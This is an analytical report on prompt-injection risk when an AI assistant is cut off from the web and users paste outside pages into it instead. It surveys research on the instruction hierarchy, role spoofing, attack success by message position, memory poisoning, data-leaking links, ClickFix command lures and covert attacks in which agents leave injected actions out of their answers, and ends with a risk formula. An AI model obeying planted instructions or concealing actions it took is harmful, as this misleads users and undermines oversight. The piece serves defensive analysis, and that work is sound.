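The small number also supports the case for separation. ESET's review covered about 15 years and could include only discovered attacks, but 17 is still tiny compared with the amount of malware that spreads over ordinary connections. Crossing an isolated network took skill and money, which probably deterred most criminals. Prompt injection through a human relay takes much less of both, since the pump supplier only has to add a line of white text to a page that buyers already copy. A restricted assistant may therefore stop a smaller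 share of determined attackers than a separated network does.

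## Whether the model obeys an instruction that its own user pasted

When an assistant opens a supplier's page, the software passes the page to the model as tool output. When the purchasing officer pastes the same page, it becomes part of the officer's own message. Developers train models to give a user's message more weight than a tool's output, so switching off the web could put the supplier's hidden line in a message the model should obey instead of in tool output it should distrust. Each instruction that people pasted would then be more dangerous than one the assistant had fetched, which is one way the displaced share D could exceed 1.

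The fear is reasonable, but the most direct experiment so far points the other way.

### Message roles and the instruction hierarchy

A model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens. The software divides the sequence into messages and labels each one with a message role to show where it came from. The main roles are system, for the standing instructions of whoever runs the product; user, for the person typing; and tool, for whatever a program returns, such as a web page. Reserved markers show where each message begins and ends. If a web page contains the characters of such a marker, the software turns them into ordinary text, so the page can't create a real boundary. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a model could therefore always find the true role by looking back to the last real marker.

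When messages conflict, the instruction hierarchy ranks system instructions above the user's and puts tool results last. If a company sets up an assistant to discuss only the company's pumps, the assistant should not write a poem for a customer who asks for one. If a user wants a neutral comparison of suppliers and a web page contains an instruction to recommend one of them, the assistant should still give the neutral comparison.

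The role assigned to a piece of text does affect whether models act on it. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 plugins that add chatbots to public websites. Eight of them let a visitor forge the conversation history, including messages in the system role, which made attempts to misuse the chatbot three to eight times as effective. In the paper's tests, injected text got chatbots to do unauthorised tasks, such as writing code, in 25–100% of cases when the roles were mixed up and in 0–25% when they were intact. But forging a system message moves text to the top of the hierarchy, whereas pasting only moves it from the bottom to the middle.

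### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI publishes its version of the hierarchy in its *Model Spec* (2025). In the October 2025 edition, plain text in a user's message has the user's authority, but quoted text, file attachments, images and tool results have no authority unless someone who has it delegates it to them.

Read literally, this means a supplier's page has the officer's authority if the officer pastes it directly into the chat, but none if the officer attaches it as a file. ChatGPT automatically converts long pastes into attachments, which makes a hidden line harder for the officer to see. Under this reading, the conversion would also make the line less binding on the model.

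OpenAI did foresee unmarked pastes, however, and says the model should try to work out where the outside text begins and ends, and treat it as if the user had put it in quotation marks. This matters most when the message is long and the user may not have noticed the instruction. In OpenAI's example, a user pastes an article of productivity tips and asks for an email summarising it. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should write the summary, point out the odd line and ask whether the user wants the instruction followed.

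That user is a human relay, and the example is easy because the planted line is unrelated to the summary and would plainly do harm. The pump supplier's line is a harder case because it concerns the product the officer asked about and triggers no risky action that would prompt the model to stop and ask. The model should still treat the line as material rather than an instruction, but first it has to recognise that the supplier wrote it.

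OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new version updates the hierarchy and adds guidance on using context to understand what people intend. Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a category called "conversational inputs", which covers documents that a user shares as well as search results and tool output. Claude should treat instructions in any of these as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but act on what the user wants. The rule applies equally whether the officer pasted the supplier's page or Claude fetched it.

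Both documents describe how models are meant to behave. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its document that its models did not yet fully follow it, so only tests can show whether pasting gives an instruction more authority in practice.

### User messages and tool results compared

*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) compared the two positions directly. Gros and Gleave, who work at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, were looking for a defence that was easy to apply. If models trust tool results least, a developer could make any untrusted text safer by presenting it as a tool result, even if no tool had fetched it.

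They gave seven models three grading tasks:

- decide whether an answer to a school maths problem is correct, given a reference answer;
- score an answer from 1 to 10;
- choose the better of two answers.

In each task, the attacker controlled an answer and wanted a good grade for it without solving the task. In the simplest layout, a single user message contained the grading instructions and the attacker's text. A second layout moved the instructions to the system message and left the attacker's text in the user message. In a third, the attacker's text arrived in a simulated tool result. Two more layouts repeated the second and third with a warning that the text might be manipulative.

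Gros and Gleave used other language models to search for good attacks on each layout, because a fixed set of attacks might have suited one layout better than another. The attacking model proposed a text, received the results on 20 items and revised it, for seven rounds. The researchers ran 18 searches for every combination of task, model and layout, and tested the best text from each search on 60 new items. The experiment shows how well an attacker can do in each position with a similar amount of effort. It does not test what happens when the same text moves from one position to the other, as it does when a user pastes it.

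On the maths problems, the attack success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.43 when everything was in one user message and 0.91 when the attacker's text was in a tool result. Out of 60 problems, the model passed about 26 worthless answers in the first case and about 55 in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 37 to 60 percentage points, so a few lucky searches are unlikely to explain it.

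Gros and Gleave made 60 comparisons, across all the models and tasks, between a layout with a tool result and one without. Attacks succeeded clearly more often in the tool position in 29 comparisons and clearly less often in one, while the other 30 showed no clear difference. The effect is less general than this count suggests, because 17 of the 29 came from the maths task, and nine of the 29, spread across the three tasks, came from the small open model Qwen3-8b.

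The single user message is the layout most like a paste, because the request and the outside text arrive together. Twenty of the 60 comparisons are between this layout and the tool result, both without warnings. Attackers did clearly better in the tool position in nine of these and clearly worse in none. The tool layout also moves the grading instructions to the system message, so the position of the outside text isn't the only difference, but according to the hierarchy that move should have made the grading instructions stronger.

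The results of the scoring task depended partly on how the software read the score. The software took the first score in the reply, so an attack could succeed by getting the model to repeat a high score before giving its real one. When Gros and Gleave repeated the searches and took the last score instead, attack success rates often fell, but the tool position was clearly more vulnerable in 11 of 18 comparisons, up from five.

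A plain warning sometimes helped a lot. On the maths task, GPT-5.4's attack success rate fell from 0.43 to 0.02 when the system message warned it about untrusted text in the user message. When the text was in a tool result instead, the rate was 0.60 without a warning and 0.63 with one. GPT-5.4 was unusual, as warnings clearly helped in only seven of 42 comparisons across all the models, tasks and positions, and clearly hurt in three.

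### How grading differs from reading an offer

Gros and Gleave suggest a possible reason why the tool position is weak. The attacks that worked on the maths task typically repeated the attacker's preferred verdict and either claimed that someone had already checked the answer or posed as an authority. In training, tools are usually right, since a calculation or search result is normally more accurate than a user's memory. Models may therefore learn to rely on tool results even though the hierarchy ranks them last.

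Accepting a text's claims is different from following its instructions, which limits what the experiment can show about agents. An attacker who wants an agent to email a file needs the model to start a new task, and the tool role might make that harder even if it makes false claims more convincing. The pump supplier's false certificate is more like the grading attacks, because it is a claim about the thing under review and the supplier succeeds if the model repeats it.

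The tests also differ from everyday use in ways that could raise or lower the rates. Most of the models answered without extended reasoning, the step-by-step working that many assistants do before they reply. When Gros and Gleave reran the maths attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with a medium amount of reasoning, the success rate in the tool position fell from 0.97 to 0.27, and the gap between the two positions shrank. But the attackers had to find one text that worked on every question, while a supplier can write a line for a single product. The layouts also marked which part was the candidate's answer, which someone who pastes an offer under a short question may not do.

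Gros and Gleave cite an earlier test with a more encouraging result for tool outputs. When the untrusted text was in the output of a dummy tool, only 1% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded. Those attacks were simple, and nobody had refined them against the model.

None of this suggests that the user role makes a model much more likely to obey a pasted instruction. Pasting can still increase the chance of obedience because it removes the page code that marks a line as hidden, as Khodayari and Acharya's tests suggested.

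### Text that sounds like the user

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. If models instead followed role labels strictly, it would matter a great deal whether the user pasted the text or the model found it by browsing.

They measured this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text under different role labels, so the probes could learn only the labels' effect on that activity. They then tested the probes on text whose style and label disagreed. When text written like a user's request was labelled as coming from a tool, the probes still put the probability that it was a user's words at 76–88% across four models, according to Gros and Gleave's summary.

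This confusion also predicts whether an attack will work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak private data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. In another test, the agent had to summarise a web page containing a fake user command to send out a file of secrets. Five of six OpenAI models obeyed in 0–2% of cases, and the sixth in 26%. When the page also contained text in the style of the model's own private reasoning, success rose to 56–70%, apparently because the models took the planted reasoning for their own.

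If a line sounds like a user's request, the assistant may give it a user's authority even when the assistant fetched it, so having the purchasing officer paste it adds little. The assistant may also treat a line in the officer's own message as content rather than an instruction if it sounds like part of a product description.

Edelman and colleagues tested imitation of the user more directly. In simulated office tasks, they placed malicious instructions in tool results, worded and formatted like new messages from the user. They also had the user give the same instructions openly, to see how often the model would refuse them no matter who gave them.

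| Model | Followed when the user gave the instruction | Followed when a tool result imitated the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

For four of the six models, an imitation of a user request in a tool result worked almost as well as a real one. A skilled attacker could therefore get something close to the user's authority through the browsing tool, and would gain little if a person pasted the page instead. For Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, the imitation was about a third less effective than a real request, so a paste might help the attacker more.

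The middle column is useful for judging pasted instructions because it shows what happens when an instruction has the user's authority. Four of the models still refused or failed to carry out more than half of these instructions. Some of the tasks were obviously malicious, such as forwarding a security code to a stranger, and a model can reject those no matter who asks.

Edelman and colleagues gave the attacker an advantage by letting the injected text through unchanged. A real browsing tool could remove or alter anything that looks like a message boundary. Chat products differ in whether they do the same to pasted text.

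Most injected instructions are less elaborate than this, and models resist plain ones better. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes tests of a command planted in a project's README file. Coding agents followed it in 8% of cases when it was at the start of the file, 4% in the middle and 2% at the end, probably because by then the agent had read enough to treat the line as more documentation. When the command imitated a system message, the order reversed, and the rate at the end of the file was 20%.

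A paste may lack some of that protective context. The officer might copy only one paragraph and ask for a summary, which is a very short task, and *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports that agents were easier to attack when the user's own task was short.

### Demands for top marks and harmless requests

The largest set of trials is more reassuring, at least for crude attacks. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, ran roughly 40,000 grading trials at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. They asked models to score 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers from 0 to 10. Some copies contained an instruction to give full marks, either as one sentence or as a long paragraph claiming absolute authority. The researchers placed the instruction at the beginning, middle or end, and repeated every combination ten times.

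Across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the instructions raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of ten. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores for the research papers rose by more than 10 percentage points when the long paragraph came at the beginning or in the middle. The instructions raised the scores given by GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

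In FAR.AI's tests, GPT-5.4 passed 28% of the worthless maths answers even in the single user message, although it is newer than GPT-5.2. Differences between the attacks probably explain much of this contrast. Wanjura and colleagues wrote two instructions in advance and used them throughout, while FAR.AI's attacking models revised theirs after seeing what worked. A right-or-wrong verdict may also be easier to change than a score built from five criteria. A supplier can revise an instruction too, by trying different wordings on a public chatbot before putting one on the page, so the Wharton figures are a better guide to careless attackers than to patient ones.

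Models that resisted the planted instruction rarely mentioned it. The three leading models did so in only 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.1%. If an assistant ignores a supplier's instruction without mentioning it, the officer doesn't learn that it was there and may later paste the same page into a weaker model.

The demand for full marks in these trials conflicted with the grading the user had asked for, whereas a model could include the ICML trap's two hidden phrases and still write a review. This may explain why the trials seem to conflict with the ICML result, in which most leading models included both phrases over 80% of the time.

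The 2025 *Model Spec* may also explain part of the difference. In it, OpenAI told its models to ignore instructions in tool results that are clearly unrelated to the task, but to follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. A line in a conference paper about what a review should contain could easily pass for a conference requirement. The model might then include the phrases to be helpful, without being confused about who wrote the line.

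Ye and colleagues suggest another reason. They think much of the resistance in current models comes from memorising what attacks look like, such as a request for a file of passwords. If so, models would recognise a demand for perfect scores as an attack but miss a request for a technical phrase.

Under either explanation, the purchasing officer is poorly protected, because an instruction to leave out a surcharge looks like ordinary editing. Tests that use alarming instructions will therefore tend to overstate how well a model resists ordinary-looking ones.

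### Newer models and their defences

The newest models in these experiments are Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all tested in Edelman and colleagues' October 2026 paper. Providers keep training against known attacks, so later models should do better on plain injections. Edelman and colleagues doubt such training will be enough. When they trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist text that sounds like a user, it remained vulnerable to text that also imitates the layout of a conversation.

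A near-zero attack success rate in a provider's own safety report needs similar caution. Ye and colleagues cite research in which human attackers who could adapt their approach reached success rates of 100% against models with near-perfect scores on standard tests. A rate measured with attacks placed in web pages that an agent fetched also may not apply to text in the user's own message.

Some defences will probably widen that gap. Edelman and colleagues propose using probes to compare the role a model perceives with the role on the label. If the model perceives part of a tool result as the user's words, the software can flag it as an attack. Their probes separated attacks from ordinary conversations almost perfectly. But when the officer pastes the supplier's page, the hidden line is labelled "user". If the model also perceives the line as the officer's own words, the two roles match and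 the software has nothing to flag. As such defences improve, an assistant with web access could become safer with a fetched page than a cut-off assistant is with a pasted one.

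## What an injected instruction can still achieve through the person

Suppose the purchasing officer has pasted in the supplier's page and the model has obeyed the hidden line in it. Cut off from the web, the assistant can only write an answer and, if its memory feature is on, save something to memory. It can't open an address or send an email by itself, as it could with web access. For anything further, the attacker needs the officer to believe the answer, click a link in it or follow its advice.

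### A wrong or slanted answer

The officer only has to use the summary for this harm to occur. The pump supplier succeeds as soon as the manager believes the false certificate or overlooks the surcharge, and security software has nothing to detect.

Rereading the summary is little help, because nothing in it shows that a surcharge is missing. Someone has to compare it with its source, and doing so in full would take most of the time the assistant was supposed to save. It is more realistic to check only the facts that decide the purchase, such as the total price and the certification, outside the chat. The body that issued the certificate can confirm it, and a purchase order that states the full price would reveal the surcharge before the company pays. Both checks also catch the model's ordinary mistakes.

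A slanted description is harder to check than a false one because it may contain no errors. For example, the summary might call a rival's pump "adequate" and this supplier's pump "proven". The officer can limit this effect by summarising each offer in a separate chat and asking for the same facts each time. A hidden instruction in one offer can then distort only that offer's summary, unless the assistant carries information from one chat to the next.

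This kind of attack is mainly useful to people with a stake in the reader's decision, such as suppliers and job applicants. A criminal who wants money or passwords has to get the reader to do more.

### A false entry in the assistant's memory

Some assistants save notes about a user and read them in later chats. An attacker can inject an instruction to save a false note, for example that the company prefers a particular supplier. If the user keeps using the assistant, an answer about valves weeks later may favour that supplier, even though nobody pasted anything hostile that day.

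Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, has observed this kind of memory poisoning, mostly through email. Microsoft (2026) warns in a summary of its *Digital Defense Report 2026* that an attacker who can place content where an agent reads it can often get that content into the agent's memory. Some agents ask a person to approve risky actions. In the red team's tests, people sometimes ignored these approval requests, and sometimes a false policy in the agent's memory bypassed them.

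A chat assistant cut off from the web has few actions for the person to approve, so a false memory will mostly lead to more slanted answers. The memory could do more damage once web access returns. For example, a saved note to add customer names to web addresses would have no effect while the connection is off, but might take effect in the first chat with web access.

Turning memory off when working with outside text prevents this. If the product lists its saved notes, a user can also delete the false ones, but most people will not think to look.

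### A link that carries private data

An injected instruction can make a model write a link with private data in the address, as Grok 3 did with a database password in Lian and colleagues' test. The person has to click the link or copy it into a browser. Their own computer then makes the request, so the block on the assistant's connections doesn't stop it.

Clicking a link can send only what fits in its address, and the model can include only what it has in the chat or in memory. A password or a confidential price would fit, but a customer database would not. If the chat contains nothing private, the link can leak almost nothing.

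Inspecting a link before clicking, as people are often told to do, can miss an attack. Many legitimate addresses contain long strings of meaningless characters, so an encoded price would not stand out. Attackers can also disguise the destination. In June 2025, Microsoft observed a campaign in which emails imitating the US Social Security Administration linked to a Google advertising address that redirected to the attackers' site, so anyone who hovered over the button saw Google's address. Typing a supplier's known address or using a bookmark is safer. A company web filter can also block unfamiliar sites, though it may let through a hacked site that the company trusts.

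According to Microsoft, "malicious link injection" made up 52% of the attack activity it observed against AI applications on its Azure cloud between July 2025 and June 2026, followed by jailbreaks at 16%. These figures don't measure how many people clicked. A malicious link may also lead to malware or a fake login page without carrying any private data in its address.

### Advice to run a command or change a setting

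A harmful command can do much more damage than a link, because it can give the attacker control of the employee's computer and everything the employee can open on it. The employee has to copy the command, open a program that runs it, paste it and press Enter. A fraud called ClickFix persuades people to take these steps.

Microsoft first saw ClickFix in emails sent between March and June 2024. A typical attack now works like this:

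1. A phishing email, a malicious advertisement or a hacked website takes the person to a page with a lure.
2. The page shows a small problem, such as a check that the visitor is human or a document that will not open.
3. When the person clicks a button to solve the problem, a script puts a command on the clipboard.
4. The page tells the person to open the Windows Run box, a small window for starting programs, then paste and press Enter.
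5. The command downloads malware, most often a program that steals passwords and other data.

The person believes they are fixing a minor fault, and the text they paste may include a fake confirmation that they are not a robot. According to MITRE's *User Execution* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, pasting the command can get past email filters and browser protections because the user runs it. The entry's examples include Kimsuky and MuddyWater, hacking groups linked to North Korea and Iran, so the method is not limited to ordinary criminals.

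Early lures sent people to Windows Terminal or PowerShell, where administrators type commands. Terminal warns users who paste several lines at once. Microsoft thinks these warnings may have deterred people, and that attackers switched to the Run box because most of their targets don't know what it is for. The Run box accepts only about 259 characters, but a short command can download the rest of the attacker's code.

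Some attacks fail even after the person has pasted the command. In a campaign against Portuguese organisations that began in May 2025, the command started a long chain of scripts meant to install Lampion, a program that steals banking information. When Microsoft investigated, the scripts did not install Lampion because the attackers had disabled the line that downloaded it.

An AI assistant could take the place of the ClickFix page. An employee might paste in a forum thread about a printer fault and ask for a solution, and an injected instruction in the thread could make the model include a harmful command in its answer. The employee asked for technical help, so a command would not be surprising, and the chat window may have a button for copying it. The purchasing officer, who asked for a comparison of pumps, would have more reason to question one. The risk is therefore probably greatest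 for people who use the assistant for technical work, some of whom have administrator rights.

An organisation can stop many of these commands, whether they come from a web page or an assistant. Microsoft suggests disabling the Run box for people who do not need it. MITRE recommends application control, which allows only approved programs to run, and a restricted mode for PowerShell. Warning people when they paste a command may also help.

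Some harmful advice involves no malware. Device codes let people sign in on equipment without a proper keyboard, such as a meeting-room screen, by entering a short code on another device. An attacker can start a sign-in and persuade someone to enter the code on the genuine login page, which gives the attacker access to that person's account. MITRE lists a tool, Kali365, that creates a real code and shows the victim where to paste it. Microsoft (2025) recorded 93% of the device code attacks it saw in the year to June 2025 in the second half of that period. The codes expire quickly, so one hidden in an old web page would be useless, but a script could add a fresh code as the person copies the text. Organisations that do not need device code sign-in can disable it.

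A steered assistant could also try to get the restriction lifted. It might tell the officer that it cannot verify the supplier's certificate in Lockdown Mode and suggest turning the mode off for this chat. On a personal account, the officer can do that with a click, which gives the steered assistant its connections back. A managed role that the user can't change would prevent this.

### What Microsoft's 47% counts

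Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* attributes 47% of initial access, the way an attacker first gets in, to ClickFix. Phishing accounted for another 35% and password spraying, which tries common passwords on many accounts, for 10%. The figures cover the year to June 2025 and come from notifications by Defender Experts, a service in which Microsoft's analysts watch for attacks on customers' systems. Security articles often leave out these limits and cite ClickFix as the cause of 47% of attacks.

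The notifications cover only this service's customers, and only what its analysts considered worth reporting. Filters stop many phishing emails before an analyst has reason to look at them, while ClickFix can get past automatic defences. ClickFix therefore probably makes up a larger share of the notifications than of all attempted attacks.

In the same report's data on cases where customers called in Microsoft's incident-response team, attackers got in through social engineering in 10% of cases and phishing in 6%. They exploited public-facing software in 11% and used valid accounts in another 11%, and the team could not identify the way in for 20%. The chart has no separate entry for ClickFix. Elsewhere, the report attributes 28% of breaches to phishing and social engineering together, apparently on a different basis, but this is still far below the combined 82% for ClickFix and phishing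 in the notifications.

The 47% also doesn't measure how often people paste when a page asks them to, and ClickFix could be a very successful fraud even if almost everyone refused. Microsoft describes film-streaming sites that sent tens of thousands of visitors a day, and possibly hundreds of thousands, to scam pages, one of which was a ClickFix lure. If 50,000 people saw such a lure and one in a thousand obeyed, the attacker would gain 50 computers.

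Still, the cases show that some people will paste a command they do not understand into their own computer, often enough for criminals to keep investing in the method. Most of these cases involve no AI model, so they are evidence of people's willingness to follow such instructions, but not of how often a steered assistant would give them.

### ClickFix during 2026

ClickFix kept growing into 2026. The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026), which presents research by the security company CTM360, cites ESET measurements showing that ClickFix grew by 517% into the first half of 2025. ESET measured another 108% increase in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months.

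CTM360 analysed over 17,000 infected web addresses that showed a fake human check, about 3,000 of which were still active at the time of writing. The infected pages looked up the lure's current location in a public blockchain record, which the attackers could change without touching the pages. The record pointed to three different sites in one day. CTM360 concludes that blocking the lure sites by name is almost worthless, which is another reason to restrict what a pasted command can do.

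Netskope Threat Labs' *ClickFix* page recorded 31% fewer ClickFix alerts in the four weeks to 30 October 2026 than in the previous four weeks, though ClickFix still ranked first worldwide among the threats the company tracks. This doesn't contradict ESET's figures, which end in June. The period is also too short to establish a trend, since one large campaign could have paused or moved to sites that Netskope's software did not recognise. Many of the alerts are for the code of lure pages, so they may follow the number of pages more closely than the number of people who paste the command.

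In its report on the year to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) still includes ClickFix-style tricks among the methods attackers use heavily to gain access. An organisation planning for 2027 should assume that its staff will keep encountering these lures, regardless of what happened in October.

### When an AI system delivers the instructions

Two episodes from 2025 bring an AI system into the fraud, one a demonstration and the other a series of real attacks.

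In August 2025 the security company CloudSEK demonstrated that a web page could make an AI summariser show an attacker's ClickFix steps to a user who asked for a summary. The page contained hidden instructions, repeated many times so that they would outweigh the visible article. This proof of concept shows that the output is possible, but not whether a real user would follow the steps.

An assistant cut off from the web could receive the same text if someone copied the whole page. The repetition that helps steer the model would also make the text easier to notice in a chat box, unless the product turned the long paste into an attachment.

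In December 2025, the security companies Huntress and Kaspersky reported real attacks in which criminals used shared chatbot conversations to infect Macs. The criminals got a chatbot to write what looked like a helpful guide, for instance to freeing disk space, with a harmful command among the steps. They published the conversation through the chatbot's sharing feature, so the page was on the chatbot's genuine website, and used search results or advertisements to bring people to it. Anyone who ran the command installed a program that steals passwords.

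In these attacks, the criminals used the chatbot themselves, and the victims read the finished conversation in their browsers. No injected instruction steered the victims' own assistants, so switching off an assistant's web access would not have protected them. The attacks are still the closest real evidence for this last step, because people ran harmful commands that appeared to come from a chatbot.

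Neither episode covers the whole route from a pasted page, through a cut-off assistant, to a command on an employee's computer. CloudSEK showed that hidden text can make a model advise someone to run a command, and the shared conversations showed that people will follow this kind of advice. An attack that combines the two is plausible, but its success rate is unknown. It could be low, since the assistant may ignore the hidden text, and an attacker who can already bring someone to a web page has little need of the assistant. The assistant is more useful for reaching people who would distrust a strange page but accept the same steps as an answer to their own question.

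### Why the answer may give no sign

A person is more likely to stop an attack if the answer looks odd. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, August 2026) measured how often the answer does look odd. The study ran 949 combinations of a user's task and an injected one in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an agent uses tools for things like banking and email. In one example, the user asks what they spent in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to change the user's password.

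The usual attack success rate measures only whether the agent carried out the injected task. Lee and colleagues divided the successes into overt ones, where the final answer gave the user some sign of the injected action, and covert ones, where it gave none. They used another model, GPT-4o, to sort them and checked a sample against human judgements.

Lee and colleagues first examined 2,087 successful attacks of existing kinds. In 68% of the covert cases, the agent had returned to the user's task after carrying out the injected one. In 71% of the overt cases, it had stopped after the injected task and written its answer. They explain that an agent's final answer tends to describe whatever the agent did last. An agent can therefore leave an attack out of its answer without intending to deceive.

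They then designed an attack that posed as a follow-up request from the user and told the agent to return to the original task afterwards. The table shows the results without defences. Its last column is the second percentage divided by the first.

| Model | Attack succeeded | Succeeded without a sign in the answer | Covert share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
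| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |

The new attack produced more covert successes than the strongest older one on all four models. On three of them, a smaller share of its successes were covert, so the gain came from succeeding more often. That share fell most on Qwen3-235B, from 79% to 65%, and by only about three percentage points on the other two. The direction to return to the user's task can still make a large difference by itself. Adding it to an attack that imitates the boundaries between chat messages raised the covert share of successes on Llama from 8% to 70%.

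Defences reduced the number of successful attacks more reliably than they made the remaining ones visible. A detector that screened tool results cut the new attack's success rate on Qwen3-235B from 55.4% to 12.4%, but 61% of the attacks that got through were still covert.

These percentages do not carry over to a cut-off assistant. All the tests involved agents with tools, and a cut-off assistant has lost most of the tools whose use it could hide from the user in its answer. The models were also old by late 2026, and each test ended after one request, so users had no later chance to notice anything wrong.

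Memory is the main exception. The model can save a false note and then write the summary the officer asked for without mentioning the note, although some products display a separate notice when they save one. In a slanted summary, the false content is in the answer itself, so the officer sees it but doesn't recognise it as false.

An attack that needs the person to click a link or run a command is harder to hide because the link or command must appear in the answer. The attacker can only make it look like a sensible part of the reply. An employee who refuses to run any command they don't understand can therefore stop the most damaging of these attacks without finding the hidden text, but that habit doesn't protect against the missing surcharge.

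## Estimating the net change in risk

Cutting an AI assistant off from the web can be worthwhile even if some attacks still succeed, as long as the overall risk falls. The remaining risk includes the risk from text people paste in and from work they take to other AI tools. A short formula can combine the two. Researchers have measured only some of its inputs, so an organisation can't use it to get a precise answer, but can use it to find which unknowns could reverse the decision.

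### A formula for the remaining risk

Consider the tasks for which the assistant used to fetch outside text by itself, and call the expected harm from injected instructions in those tasks the old risk. After the restriction, people paste in the text for some of these tasks, move some to unapproved tools, and drop the rest or do them without AI. The remaining risk, as a share of the old risk, is

R = m·s·(1 − d)·a·h + w·k

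where

- m is the share of tasks for which people now paste or upload the outside text;
- s is the share of injected instructions that survive the trip;
- d is the share of those that someone notices and removes;
- a is how readily the model obeys pasted instructions compared with fetched ones;
- h is the harm from each obeyed instruction compared with before;
- w is the share of tasks that people move to unapproved tools;
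- k is the risk of such a task compared with an average task before the restriction.

If R is 1, the restriction has not changed the risk, and if R is above 1, it has increased the risk. R estimates the displaced share D from the first section, but it ignores text people were already pasting before the change.

### A worked example

Suppose a purchasing department used its assistant to read suppliers' pages for 100 tasks a month. After the restriction, staff paste in the text for 60 of them, take 10 to unapproved tools, and do the other 30 without AI or not at all. All the numbers in this example are assumptions.

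For data theft, assume that half of the injected instructions survive copying (s = 0.5) and that staff notice and remove 5% of those (d = 0.05). The model obeys pasted instructions as readily as fetched ones (a = 1). An obeyed instruction does a fifth of the harm it did before, because the assistant can no longer send data out by itself (h = 0.2). The unapproved tools are exactly as risky as the old assistant (k = 1). Then

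R = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.95 × 1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.057 + 0.1 = 0.157

About 16% of the injection risk remains after assistants are cut off from the web. Almost two thirds of that comes from people switching to unapproved tools, because a task moved to one keeps all of its original risk. People paste web text into the assistant six times as often as they switch, but a pasted task keeps less than a tenth of its original risk.

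The result is worse for wrong answers, which OpenAI says Lockdown Mode doesn't prevent. A false certificate does the same harm whether or not the assistant is connected to the web, so h is 1.

The unapproved tools could also be riskier than the old assistant. An employee might use a weaker model, or a personal account that can also read their email and lacks the company's controls. The third row of the table uses k = 5 to represent this.

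| Case | From pasted text | From unapproved tools | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 0.057 | 0.100 | 0.157 |
| Wrong answers (h = 1) | 0.285 | 0.100 | 0.385 |
| Data theft, riskier unapproved tools (k = 5) | 0.057 | 0.500 | 0.557 |

The restriction helps in all three cases, but the example assumes that the other 30 tasks carry no risk. In Lockdown Mode the assistant can still read cached pages. If staff did all 30 tasks using cached pages that contained the same instructions as the live ones, the remaining risk would rise by 0.3 × h, to 0.217 for data theft and 0.685 for wrong answers.

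### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input of the data-theft example at a time. The ranges are rough judgements.

| Input | Value in the example | Range tried | Remaining risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m, pasting | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.12 to 0.19 | No direct measurement |
| s, survival | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.11 to 0.21 | A large web survey and copying tests |
| d, noticing | 0.05 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.16 to 0.13 | One small reading test |
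| a, obedience | 1 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 0.13 to 0.30 | Experiments that point in different directions |
| h, harm | 0.2 | 0.05 to 1 | 0.11 to 0.39 | Known blocks and known ways round them, but no rate |
| w, switching | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.06 to 0.36 | Surveys of forbidden AI use in other settings |
| k, risk after switching | 1 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.11 to 0.56 | None |

Switching and the risk after switching can each move the result by 0.3 or more, but nobody has measured either for a restricted assistant. Survival has better evidence, but even a tenfold difference in it moves the result by only about 0.1. The closest figures for w come from cases like that of the ICML reviewers, where Agarwal and colleagues caught 506 reviewers using a model after agreeing not to. That figure is a count of people, so it can't be used directly for w, which is a share of tasks.

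The value for s is a compromise. In Khodayari and Acharya's survey, copying could pick up at most about 30% of the planted instructions and saving the page 47%, but a supplier who expects buyers to paste would get a larger share through. The 5% for noticing is generous, because none of the 15 people who reviewed Kao and colleagues' doctored files recognised the attack.

The range for a comes from two experiments. In FAR.AI's maths test, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 worked about half as often in a user message as in a tool result. The models Khodayari and Acharya tested followed instructions in plain text about 3.5 times as often as in page code. Ye and colleagues give a reason to expect a value nearer 1. They wrapped one data-theft command in 212 templates, some of which stated that the text came from the user. Those statements made the models treat fetched text more like a user's words, which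 narrows the gap between fetching and pasting.

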